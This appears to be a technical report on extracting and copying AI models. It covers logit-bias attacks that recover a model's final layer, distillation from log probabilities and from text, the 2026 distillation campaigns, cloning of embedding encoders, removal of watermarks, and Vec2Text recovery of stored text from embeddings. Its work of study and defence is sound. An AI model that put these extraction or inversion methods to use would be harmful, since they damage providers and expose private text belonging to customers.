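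The paper is inconsistent about how many layers the attack recovered. Carlini and colleagues write in one passage that the full attack worked on all five models, but they write in the notes to their results that they did not run it on the last three, "to preserve security of the weights". They therefore demonstrated the recovery of two complete layers, both from small, older models. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they demonstrated only the recovery of the width.

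*Pandora's White-Box* (2024), a paper on detecting and extracting training data, wrongly gives $2,000 as the estimated cost of extracting GPT-4's projection matrix. Carlini and colleagues made that estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4's API had the same weakness at the time, but they did not report an attack on it.

Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the cost of recovering the image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Their estimate was $410 to $512 if the API always gave the same answer to the same query. OpenAI's API did not, and allowing for its variation raised the estimate to $2,724. Neither group recovered the whole layer of a gpt-3.5-turbo model, but both groups' estimates suggest that a few thousand dollars would have been enough.

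### Disclosure and the change to the API

Carlini and colleagues had a working attack in November 2023. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, including Google and OpenAI, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked on their services. Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

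After OpenAI's change, logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer affected the log probabilities the API returned. In the toy model, a bias of 5 on "moon" would still make "moon" the likely choice, but the API would list "mat" at −0.408 and "sofa" at −1.408, as if there were no bias.

The change also removed a legitimate feature. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer wrote that they had set a bias of 100 on certain tokens so that the list of top log probabilities would contain only those tokens. This stopped working after 3 March, and they asked for a workaround.

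Carlini and colleagues defended publication on the grounds that the weakness existed whether or not they reported it, and that malicious users would probably find it too. Work by two other groups supports them on how easy it was to find. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris and colleagues had already described a way to recover full outputs through logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues, working independently, were using that method on gpt-3.5-turbo only weeks before OpenAI blocked it.

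### Recovery without log probabilities

OpenAI's change made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it, because an attacker can use logit bias to infer logits even when the API returns only text. Setting the temperature to zero removes randomness from the output, so the model always chooses the token with the highest logit. In the toy model, a bias of 1.9 on "moon" leaves "mat" as the answer, while a bias of 2.1 changes the answer to "moon". The switch happens at 2, the gap between their logits. An attacker can find that point by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

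Carlini and colleagues found that testing many tokens per query was much more efficient than testing one at a time. The table compares the methods by the average number of queries per score and the number of correct bits.

| What the API returns | Method | Queries per score | Correct binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities | Reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log probability only | Bias of −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
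| Chosen token only | One token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without log probabilities, the best method needed about 15 times as many queries per score and was less precise. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the overall cost was about ten times higher, which would raise their estimates for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models to roughly $20,000 and $80,000. Finlayson and colleagues assumed a less efficient method and estimated $16,384, compared with $410 for their cheapest method with log probabilities. These sums might deter a curious researcher but would be small for a large company.

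Under the assumptions that Carlini and colleagues made, a better search method could not have reduced the number of queries much further. OpenAI let users bias at most 300 tokens per query, so each answer identifies one of about 300 possibilities and provides a little over 8 bits of information. By the researchers' formula, recovering each score to 18 bits of precision would take at least three queries, compared with the 3.7 they achieved.

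This limit assumes that the scores are independent, which they are not in a real model. Once someone knows the image, about d scores determine the whole list. Finlayson and colleagues therefore warned that providers should not rely on high costs alone, because one person could pay to extract the image and publish it for others to use.

All of these methods need logit bias, and Ellis and colleagues found that most commercial APIs no longer offer it.

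### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer but, in 2024, saw no obvious way to reach the next. They wrote in their blog post that the attack could "probably not" extend to a whole model, at least not directly. The method relies on W preserving weighted sums, which the nonlinear steps in the blocks below W do not do.

An attacker who recovers W can convert any full list of scores back into the hidden state that produced it, in the unknown coordinates. Khilar again used an artificial network to study what these hidden states could reveal about the block just below W. The network's hidden state had 64 numbers, but its inputs varied in only 8 directions and passed through a feed-forward block with 32 neurons.

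The singular values suggested that the hidden states filled 40 dimensions, but Khilar found that within small neighbourhoods they varied in only 7 or 8. Similarly, a circle needs a two-dimensional plane to contain it, but a point on the circle can move only forwards or backwards. Comparing the two measurements revealed a narrow bottleneck below the last layer, which the original attack would have missed.

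The attack could not recover the weights of the block. Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights (87.5%) in the first of its two matrices without affecting any output, because they acted only on directions that the inputs never used. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other also left every output the same, so the scores do not determine even the number of neurons in the block. Khilar concludes that the attack stops at one layer because the outputs lack the necessary information, and that a better technique would not help.

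That conclusion may be too strong for real models. The 87.5% comes from the choice to use 8 of 64 directions, and it would fall to zero if the inputs used all 64. In the open models that Carlini and colleagues tested, the final hidden states used all or nearly all of their dimensions, so the inputs to the block below may well do the same. Khilar also leaves a proof for realistic architectures as an open problem.

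A competitor who wants a working copy of a production model does not need the weights that never affect an output, although someone who wants the original file does. The inability to recover those weights is therefore weak evidence against a functionally equivalent copy of the deeper layers. Stronger evidence is that the known methods for exact extraction do not work on networks of this size and type.

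Carlini and colleagues write that there "appear to be no immediate practical consequences" of learning the projection layer, but they suggest that it might strengthen other attacks, or reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works if the last layer changes after a customer trains a model. *Pandora's White-Box* explores one such use by simulating an attacker with a stolen projection layer who tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data.

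Carlini and colleagues leave open whether this kind of extraction threatens providers more than distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the answers of the provider's model.

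## Distilled copies and how much log probabilities add to them

Distillation copies what a model can do without recovering any of its weights. A new model, the student, trains on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the student traditionally often learned from the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs, but the term now also covers training on text the teacher wrote and using the teacher to judge the student's answers. Both newer methods work with text-only access, so log probabilities help a copier only if they make the copy better or cheaper.

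### What one sampled word leaves out

Suppose a student model is trained to copy a teacher, the toy model that completes "The cat sat on the". The teacher gives "mat" a probability of 66.5%, "sofa" 24.5% and "moon" 9.0%. The student starts at 33.3% for each. Each training step moves a token's logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

If the student sees all the teacher's probabilities, it is trained to match them. If it sees only text, its target is 100% for the word the teacher wrote and 0% for the others. The table shows the direction and relative size of the first training step.

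| What the student sees | "mat" | "sofa" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | +0.33 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| The teacher wrote "mat" | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The teacher wrote "moon" | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

From the full list of probabilities, the student learns that "sofa" is a reasonable ending and "moon" is a poor one. Training on the single word "mat" lowers the probability of both equally. About one time in eleven, the teacher outputs "moon", and training on that word makes the student more likely to choose a poor ending.

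These errors cancel over many samples, because the average step from text equals the step from the full list. But to estimate the probability of "sofa" with a typical error of one percentage point, the student would need about 1,850 samples of the same prompt, while the log probabilities give it in one query.

Researchers usually measure the remaining gap between teacher and student with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

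KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. The divergence is zero when the two match, and it starts at 0.27 for the toy student.

Training a model on another model's full probabilities can require much less data than training it on ordinary labels. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained speech recognizers to classify short slices of audio. A network trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of test slices correctly. A network trained on a teacher model's probabilities for the same 3% reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% achieved with ordinary labels for all the data.

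However, a language model's text carries much more information than a label. A written solution to a mathematics problem contains hundreds of tokens that show the student which steps to take and in what order. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by their reasoning model R1. This training did not need R1's log probabilities. One student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The same starting model reached only 47.0% when it was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems it tries itself.

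### A test of scores against text

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two kinds of access in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for 3,000 steps on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. This raised its accuracy on test problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. They used the trained version as the teacher and started each student from the original version.

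The main measure is the share of the teacher's added skill that a student recovers. A student that scores 26.9% recovers (26.9 − 4.0) / (44.6 − 4.0), or 56%. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| What the student trained on | Test accuracy | Added skill regained |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, no teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
| Mathematics prompts with top-K scores | 8.8% | 12% |
| Mathematics prompts with full scores | 26.9% | 56% |
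| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |
| Written solutions, plus scores | 45.7% | 103% |

The student with top-K scores solved only about 7 more of the 500 test problems than one with no teacher. Full scores helped much more, but text alone recovered nearly everything.

An API with top-K access can give away more than the 12% of a model's skill that students recovered from scores alone. Those students saw the teacher's predictions at positions in the prompts, but never a solution that the teacher had written. A customer of a real API gets log probabilities together with the model's answer. Nie and colleagues accept this and treat access to scores along a generated answer as equivalent to text access.

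The last two rows are therefore the most useful for judging what scores add to text. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 45.7%, or about 14 more problems solved. Part of this small gain may be luck or come from the Wikipedia text that the last student also used. But training on text had already recovered 96% of the skill, which left hardly any room for the scores to help.

The setting also made copying unusually easy. The student and teacher had the same architecture, vocabulary and initial weights, so the student had to learn only what 3,000 training steps had changed. Some of that change may not have been mathematical skill. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-0.6B's base version a score of about 60% on GSM8K when the prompt includes four worked examples. The 4.0% starting score was probably low partly because the model was not giving answers in the form the test required. Written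 solutions show that form directly, unlike scores on the questions.

Nie and colleagues call their setting closer to an upper bound and leave open how much skill would transfer between models of different families or sizes. When they used a larger Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters as the teacher, training the small student on top-K scores no longer brought its probabilities closer to the teacher's than training without a teacher did. Full scores still helped slightly, reducing the KL divergence from 0.559 to 0.512, but the test did not measure skill. For distillation from text, the R1 students are better evidence, since they were larger and all came from other companies' model families.

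Log probabilities may help more when the teacher scores text that the student has written. The Qwen3 report gives an example from within one company, in which an 8-billion-parameter student trained on text from larger Qwen3 models scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. The student then wrote its own answers and trained to match a teacher's logits at each token, which raised its score to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took about ten times as much computing time and produced a lower score.

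Alibaba had full access to its own teacher, which an outsider would not have. OpenAI's chat API returns log probabilities only for tokens that OpenAI's model generates, not for a student's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of this training that needs no scores. A second network learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student is rewarded for answers that the network mistakes for the teacher's. A company with log probabilities might still copy a model more cheaply than one without them, but text is enough to train a student on its own attempts.

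### Why similar probabilities don't guarantee similar skill

Nie and colleagues also measured how closely each student's probabilities matched the teacher's, using the share of the KL divergence that the student closed compared with a student that had no teacher. The student with full scores on mathematics prompts closed 99% of the gap and regained 56% of the skill, while the one with top-K scores closed 98% and regained 12%.

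The results were even odder for two students trained on Wikipedia text with top-K scores. One closed 60% of the gap with the teacher but regained only 7% of the skill. The other regained 28%, even though it ended up further from the teacher than a student trained without one.

One reason is that the researchers measured the probabilities on Wikipedia text. A student model can closely match the teacher's predictions on an encyclopedia article and still be unable to solve a word problem. Nie and colleagues themselves treat the 98% and 99% figures as sanity checks.

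KL divergence also covers the whole distribution, while the output of a model that always picks its most likely token depends only on which token ranks first. In a related run, a student of the second kind chose the same top token as the teacher 81% of the time, compared with 76% for the first kind, but it distorted the rest of the distribution. The tests used the most likely token at every step, so this distortion may have done little harm.

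Averages over tokens can also hide large differences on long tasks. Suppose a solution takes 100 tokens and any wrong token spoils it. A student that chooses correctly 99% of the time and one that does so 99.9% of the time would look almost the same on a test of single tokens, but the first would finish about 37% of its solutions without an error and the second about 90%.

The split was weaker for programming than for mathematics. Nie and colleagues trained another teacher on short Python problems, which raised the share of its programs that passed the tests from 2% to 29%. Students acquired 46% of that gain from top-K scores, 44% from full scores and 100% from text. The difference between 46% and 44% is well within the variation between runs, so top-K scores were as useful as full ones here. The 12% result for mathematics should therefore not be taken as a general limit on what top-K scores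 can transfer.

### What top-K access leaves unknown

A customer with top-K access can't see the scores of the remaining tokens, so many distributions may fit the scores that the API returned. Nie and colleagues measure this uncertainty as the greatest possible total variation distance between two distributions that fit. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each token. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

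The answer depends on whether the API returns log probabilities or only logits. Logits leave out the normalizer, the sum that softmax divides by, so the customer does not know how much probability the hidden tokens share. For logits, the greatest distance is

U = (V − K)·exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K)·exp(τ))

where V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest logit shown, and Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the tokens shown. In the toy model with K = 2, the API would show logits of 2 for "mat" and 1 for "sofa". The hidden logit of "moon" could be anything up to 1. Z is 7.389 + 2.718 = 10.107, so U = 2.718 / 12.825 = 0.21. The customer knows only that "moon" has a probability between 0% and 21%.

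If the API returns log probabilities, the customer can find the 9% for "moon" by subtraction and then knows every probability. With a real vocabulary, subtraction gives only the total probability of the hidden tokens, not the probability of each one. The greatest distance then usually equals that total.

For the mathematics teacher, whose vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, U averaged 0.908 at K = 20 when the normalizer was hidden, because each of the other 151,916 tokens could in principle score almost as high as the twentieth. Raising K to 100 reduced the average only to 0.809. With log probabilities, the average at K = 20 was 0.176.

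Nie and colleagues focus more on the first case, which is harder for the attacker. But OpenAI's API returns true log probabilities, so 0.176 is the better guide to what its customers can't see. That figure is still a worst case, because a customer can often guess which hidden tokens are plausible from the visible ones or from a similar open model.

Knowing the teacher's base model can help even when the normalizer is hidden. If training had raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, U at K = 20 would fall from 0.908 to 0.492. That assumption was false for the mathematics teacher, because training raised some logits by more than 5 at 21% of the positions tested.

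All these limits treat each position separately. They assume that the response to one prompt reveals nothing about the hidden scores for another, which is untrue of real language models because all of a model's scores lie in its low-dimensional image. The mathematics teacher has a hidden dimension of 1,024, so 20 scores are far too few to work out the rest, but they are more informative than the per-position limit implies.

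### Learning a model from its probabilities

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studied a similar structure that extends beyond the next token. The paper considers a table with one row for each prompt and one column for each combination of a possible continuation and a next token. Each entry is the model's centred log probability for that token after the prompt and the continuation. The paper found that a low-rank matrix closely approximates this table for real language models.

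The earlier argument about the projection layer explains the low rank only for the next token. For longer continuations, each added token passes through all the model's layers, and those layers don't force the rows to be weighted sums of one another. In that case, the low rank is an empirical finding from trained models.

In the earlier four-token example, the third prompt's scores equalled 1.4 times the first prompt's scores plus 0.2 times the second's. If the same relationship holds for every continuation, someone can use the model's probabilities after the first two prompts to predict how it would continue the third, without submitting the third prompt.

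In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, the same three researchers turned this into a method for copying a model. They proved that an algorithm can learn any model with approximately low logit rank by querying its conditional probabilities, and that the work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The copy reproduces the model's behaviour but need not share its weights or architecture, so Khilar's examples of weights that can't be recovered don't rule out this method.

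The theorem is a reason to doubt that depth or nonlinearity alone protects a model, but it doesn't show that anyone could afford to copy a commercial one this way. A polynomial number of queries can still be enormous, and the proof assumes access to full probabilities, which Nie and colleagues note that most real APIs do not return. A customer could estimate them by sampling the same prompt repeatedly, but a token with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million samples. Hiding scores probably helps most here, because the method depends on small probabilities that text almost never reveals.

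### What the 2026 distillation campaigns collected

The companies accused of copying commercial models in 2026 seem to have relied on text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

| Company | Exchanges | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive topics |
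| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model.

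Other American companies made similar accusations. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect model outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported further attacks on Claude by seven labs based in China.

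The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on distillation by companies based in China. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They also accuse Moonshot of using a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

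The advisory's details are less convincing than its general claim. It says DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's first release in January. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which may explain part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. Anyone can run that model and read every logit, so its inclusion is not evidence of a weakness in a closed API.

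DeepSeek had denied part of the charge before these reports appeared. Its researchers told the reviewers of their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-generated text. Anthropic's count also leaves room for doubt about how much DeepSeek gained from Claude, because the 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of the total and less than a fifth of the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 students.

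Anthropic's February report does not mention log probabilities. The tactics in the agencies' summary also concern text, including the extraction of chains of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. In 2025, Anthropic's guide for developers switching from OpenAI's API listed the log-probability setting among those that Claude's API ignored, so the campaigns against Claude, at least, probably had no log probabilities to collect.

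OpenAI and Google offer some log probabilities, and a copier could have used them without anyone reporting it. But they would have been awkward to use, because log probabilities refer to the teacher's own tokens and different model families divide text differently. Qwen3 has 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary, for example, while Llama 3.2 has 128,256. A student can train on another model's text without converting between vocabularies.

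### How much hidden reasoning is worth

Copiers have gone to more trouble to obtain reasoning text. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and many providers hide it or show only a summary. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, fear of distillation is the likely reason Google quickly stopped showing Gemini's reasoning to users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a campaign that had sought the hidden reasoning of the company's models since early July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models and did not break OpenAI's encryption or enter a database.

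OpenAI has tested whether student models learn more from a model's exact reasoning than from a summary of it. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarizes the experiment from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, in which students learned coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after both groups had some further reinforcement learning. OpenAI is concerned that skills useful for defending computer systems can also help someone attack them, and that the maker of a copy may not add comparable safeguards.

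Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, while a real copier would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning. When they added that step, some defences that had seemed effective stopped working. Data that is easy to get from current APIs improved the students' reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did.

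The two results may be compatible. O'Shei describes the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's experiment as "lightweight", and more of it might have closed the gap. The substitutes for hidden reasoning may also have differed in quality. OpenAI gave its student models high-level summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues warn about any output that lets someone approximately reconstruct the reasoning. The step-by-step explanations that DeepSeek allegedly requested from Claude are one such reconstruction.

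If Javaheri and colleagues are right, hiding reasoning mostly makes copying take more compute, because the copier has to make up for the missing reasoning with reinforcement learning. That could still hinder a company with few chips, but it would do much less to stop a large lab, the kind of copier that Anthropic and the US agencies describe.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have made their models harder to distil. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods reduced the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's internal tests, but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure how much text gets out, not how good a student model someone could train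 on the answers and summaries that remain available.

O'Shei objects that the policy also hurts paying customers. The first sign that an automated process is going wrong often appears in the chain of thought, and someone who can read it may be able to stop an agent before it does damage.

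## Embedding services, copied encoders and recovered text

A language model provider can stop returning log probabilities and still sell text, but a company that sells text embeddings has to return the vector, because the vector is both the product and the model's whole output.

A competitor can collect those vectors and use them to train a copy of the provider's model, which hurts the provider. Someone who gets hold of a customer's stored vectors may be able to recover the text behind them, which hurts the customer and anyone the text describes.

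### Training a copy to match the vectors

An attacker can copy a text or image encoder by sending it a set of inputs, saving the vectors it returns, and training a student encoder to produce the same vectors. This is distillation with vectors instead of a teacher's words or probabilities. Suppose the original returns (0.6, 0.8) for a sentence and the student returns (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring this similarity closer to 1 across all the inputs.

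A copied model learns more from vectors than from labels. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) copied an image encoder trained on unlabelled photographs. A classifier built on the original encoder was 79.0% accurate. One built on a copy trained from vectors reached 75.5%, while a copy trained only from a classifier's labels reached 66.9%.

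The researchers also copied a larger encoder, trained on 1.2 million images, using 250,000 queries. The copy did almost as well as the original at recognizing types of clothing (90.2% accuracy against 91.9%) but much worse at sorting photographs into 100 categories (57.0% against 71.5%).

*StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to copy an encoder with far fewer queries. Encoders of this kind learn to give nearly the same vector to a photograph and a mirrored or recoloured version of it. The attacker can therefore query the encoder once per image and train the student to return that vector for altered versions too. The table shows how well classifiers built on different encoders recognized traffic signs.

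| Encoder | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 80.7% |
| Attacker's own, trained on 2,500 images | 0 | 71.4% |
| Copy, without altered images | 2,500 | 51.5% |
| Copy, reusing vectors for altered images | 2,500 | 79.2% |
| Copy, with a new query for each altered image | 252,500 | 79.1% |

Liu and colleagues then copied a commercial encoder from Clarifai using 5,000 queries, which cost $16. On four image-recognition tasks, classifiers built on the copy were 95% to 102% as accurate as those built on the original. The vectors used to train and test the original's four classifiers cost $931.60.

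These tests probably overstate how good the copies are. The tasks were simple ones such as reading digits, and the attacker's own encoder scored 71.4% on traffic signs without any queries. Several copies beat their originals at reading house numbers, perhaps because the attacker's images were closer to that task than the original training data was. For harder tasks, the 14-point gap that Dziedzic and colleagues found is a better guide, although they used a different method and different encoders.

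Text encoders are also cheap to copy. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the best embedding models then sold by OpenAI and Cohere for under $300 each. Collecting vectors for about 8.7 million search queries and web passages cost $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's. They then trained a 340-million-parameter version of BERT for 268 hours on one graphics processor, rented for about $198.

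The table gives their results on a 100-point scale, where a higher score means the search ranked relevant documents closer to the top. In the last column, the copy embeds only the queries, and the original has already embedded the documents.

| Model and test | Original | Copy | Copy for queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, web search | 71.7 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| OpenAI, 17 other collections | 52.5 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
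| Cohere, web search | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| Cohere, 17 other collections | 52.8 | 47.1 | 51.9 |

The copies did best on web search because their training data came from the same source. They lost about six points on the other collections, which cover subjects such as medicine and finance.

Someone who only wanted a good encoder had little reason to copy one, though. Tamber and colleagues mention that another team had already trained an encoder from a smaller version of BERT, and it scored 55.1 on a standard retrieval benchmark, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's. The advantage of a copy is that it works with vectors the original has already produced. For example, a customer with a large collection embedded by Cohere could use a copy to search it without paying for each new query.

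Tamber and colleagues think Cohere's model was easier to copy because it was probably built on BERT, like the student model they trained to imitate it. Cohere had published its model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and it was the same as BERT's. The company had also published free vectors for the web passages the researchers used. The researchers advise providers to start from a model that outsiders can't guess and to avoid publishing details that reveal which one it is.

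### Altering and marking the vectors

A provider has to return the vectors, but it can change them slightly to hinder copying. Liu and colleagues rounded every number to one decimal place. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 80.7% to 72.9% for customers, but only from 79.4% to 77.1% for the copied encoder. The rounding errors differ from image to image, so a copy trained on thousands of vectors can probably average them out.

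Changes designed to spoil the copy's training worked better against the copier but still greatly reduced customers' accuracy. The strongest version cut the copy's accuracy to 40.3% and customers' to 56.9%, even though Liu and colleagues assumed that the provider knew exactly how the copier would train. Dziedzic and colleagues got a more favourable result with random noise, which lowered a copy's performance by up to 10% and customers' by 1% to 2%. However, the copier in that test did not try to adapt.

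Detecting copiers by their queries is also difficult. Customers of an embedding service may send almost any kind of text or image, so a copier who sends ordinary data doesn't stand out.

A watermark may help a provider prove that someone copied its encoder, though it doesn't prevent the copying. *Are You Copying My Model?*, by Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), introduced EmbMarker, a watermarking scheme for text encoders. The provider chooses a secret vector and a secret set of trigger words. When a text contains trigger words, the service mixes some of the secret vector into the text's embedding, using a larger share when there are more triggers. A copy trained on these embeddings learns to do the same. To test a suspected copy, the provider sends it some texts full of trigger words and some without any, then checks whether the first group's embeddings are closer to the secret vector.

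Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the best trigger words depend on the texts a copier will send, which the provider doesn't know in advance. The mark also grows steadily with the number of triggers, so even a text with only a few triggers gets a slightly altered vector. The researchers would prefer vectors to stay normal until the number of triggers reaches a threshold.

An attack called CSE can remove EmbMarker's watermark and leave the vectors useful, according to the paper that introduced another watermark, WARDEN. Later schemes try to repair such weaknesses. According to a summary in *HaloMark* (2026), WARDEN spreads the mark over several secret directions to resist removal by clustering, ESpeW marks only a few positions that depend on the text, and WET applies a linear transformation to the vectors. WET was a response to paraphrasing, in which a copier averages the vectors of several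 rewordings of a text to dilute the effect of any trigger words.

*HaloMark* adds that none of these schemes is designed to resist an attacker who has matching pairs of marked and unmarked vectors. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) still lists robustness against removal as a design goal, so the problem seems unsettled.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested a different kind of mark on image encoders. They trained the original encoder to record in its vectors whether an image was rotated by more or less than 180 degrees. Predictions from an unrelated encoder's vectors were right about half the time, while predictions from copies' vectors were right significantly more often. The researchers argued that removing this mark would take about as much work as training a new encoder, but they left a full test for later. Such a mark can help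 only if the provider can query the suspected copy, which it usually can't if the copier uses the model in private.

### Recovering text by guessing and correcting

Many customers keep their vectors in a vector database, a service that finds the stored vectors closest to a query. Some send the database only the vectors and keep the documents on their own systems, assuming that nobody can read text from a list of numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption is unsafe for short texts.

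They assumed that the attacker has a vector e and can query the encoder φ that produced it. The attacker wants the text x̂ whose own vector is most similar to e:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Nobody can try every possible text, so Morris and colleagues developed a method called Vec2Text. They trained one model on millions of passages and their vectors to generate a first guess at the text behind a target vector. A second model takes the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and generates a corrected version. The attacker embeds that version and repeats the correction.

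In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but gave his birthday as 11 August 1974 and his birthplace as Erlangen. Its vector had a similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second guess had the right year and profession and a similarity of 0.99. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

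| Encoder | Average length | Exact on first guess | Exact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, an open model | 32 tokens | 0% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | 0% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |

The often-quoted 92% exact-match rate applies to an open encoder and passages of about two dozen words. For ada-002, the rate fell from 61% to 8% when the texts were two and a half times as long. A text can still leak without an exact match, and most of the words in the longer reconstructions were correct.

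The corrections depend on feedback from the encoder. In a separate test with 50 rounds and a simpler search, a model that received the vector of each new guess recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for a model that edited its guesses without that feedback. The best results also required a wider search, which followed several possible corrections at once and raised exact recovery of short texts embedded with ada-002 from 14.8% to 60.9%.

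Morris and colleagues then tried the method on hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted fake names. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. The attack on GTR-base recovered 89% of full names and reproduced 26% of the notes exactly. It was better at recovering common words such as "arrived" than specialized medical terms. Recovering the names may matter more for privacy than recovering the exact note.

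Newer commercial encoders are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and tested both encoders on texts of 60 to 80 characters, roughly a dozen words. The table shows how many of 800 texts of each kind they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

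| Type of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The high rate for health-related text doesn't show that medical records are especially exposed. The texts were chatbot prompts, and many may have followed the same pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...". A model could guess part of such a prompt without the vector, and Elaasar and Lopes did not run a comparison that would separate these guesses from text recovered using the vector. They also did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details.

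However, they used at most five rounds of correction and followed only one guess at a time. Morris and colleagues' wider search quadrupled the rate of exact recovery for ada-002, so a more thorough attack might well recover more from the newer models. The low rates for GTR-base also don't contradict the earlier 92%, because the searches and test texts differed.

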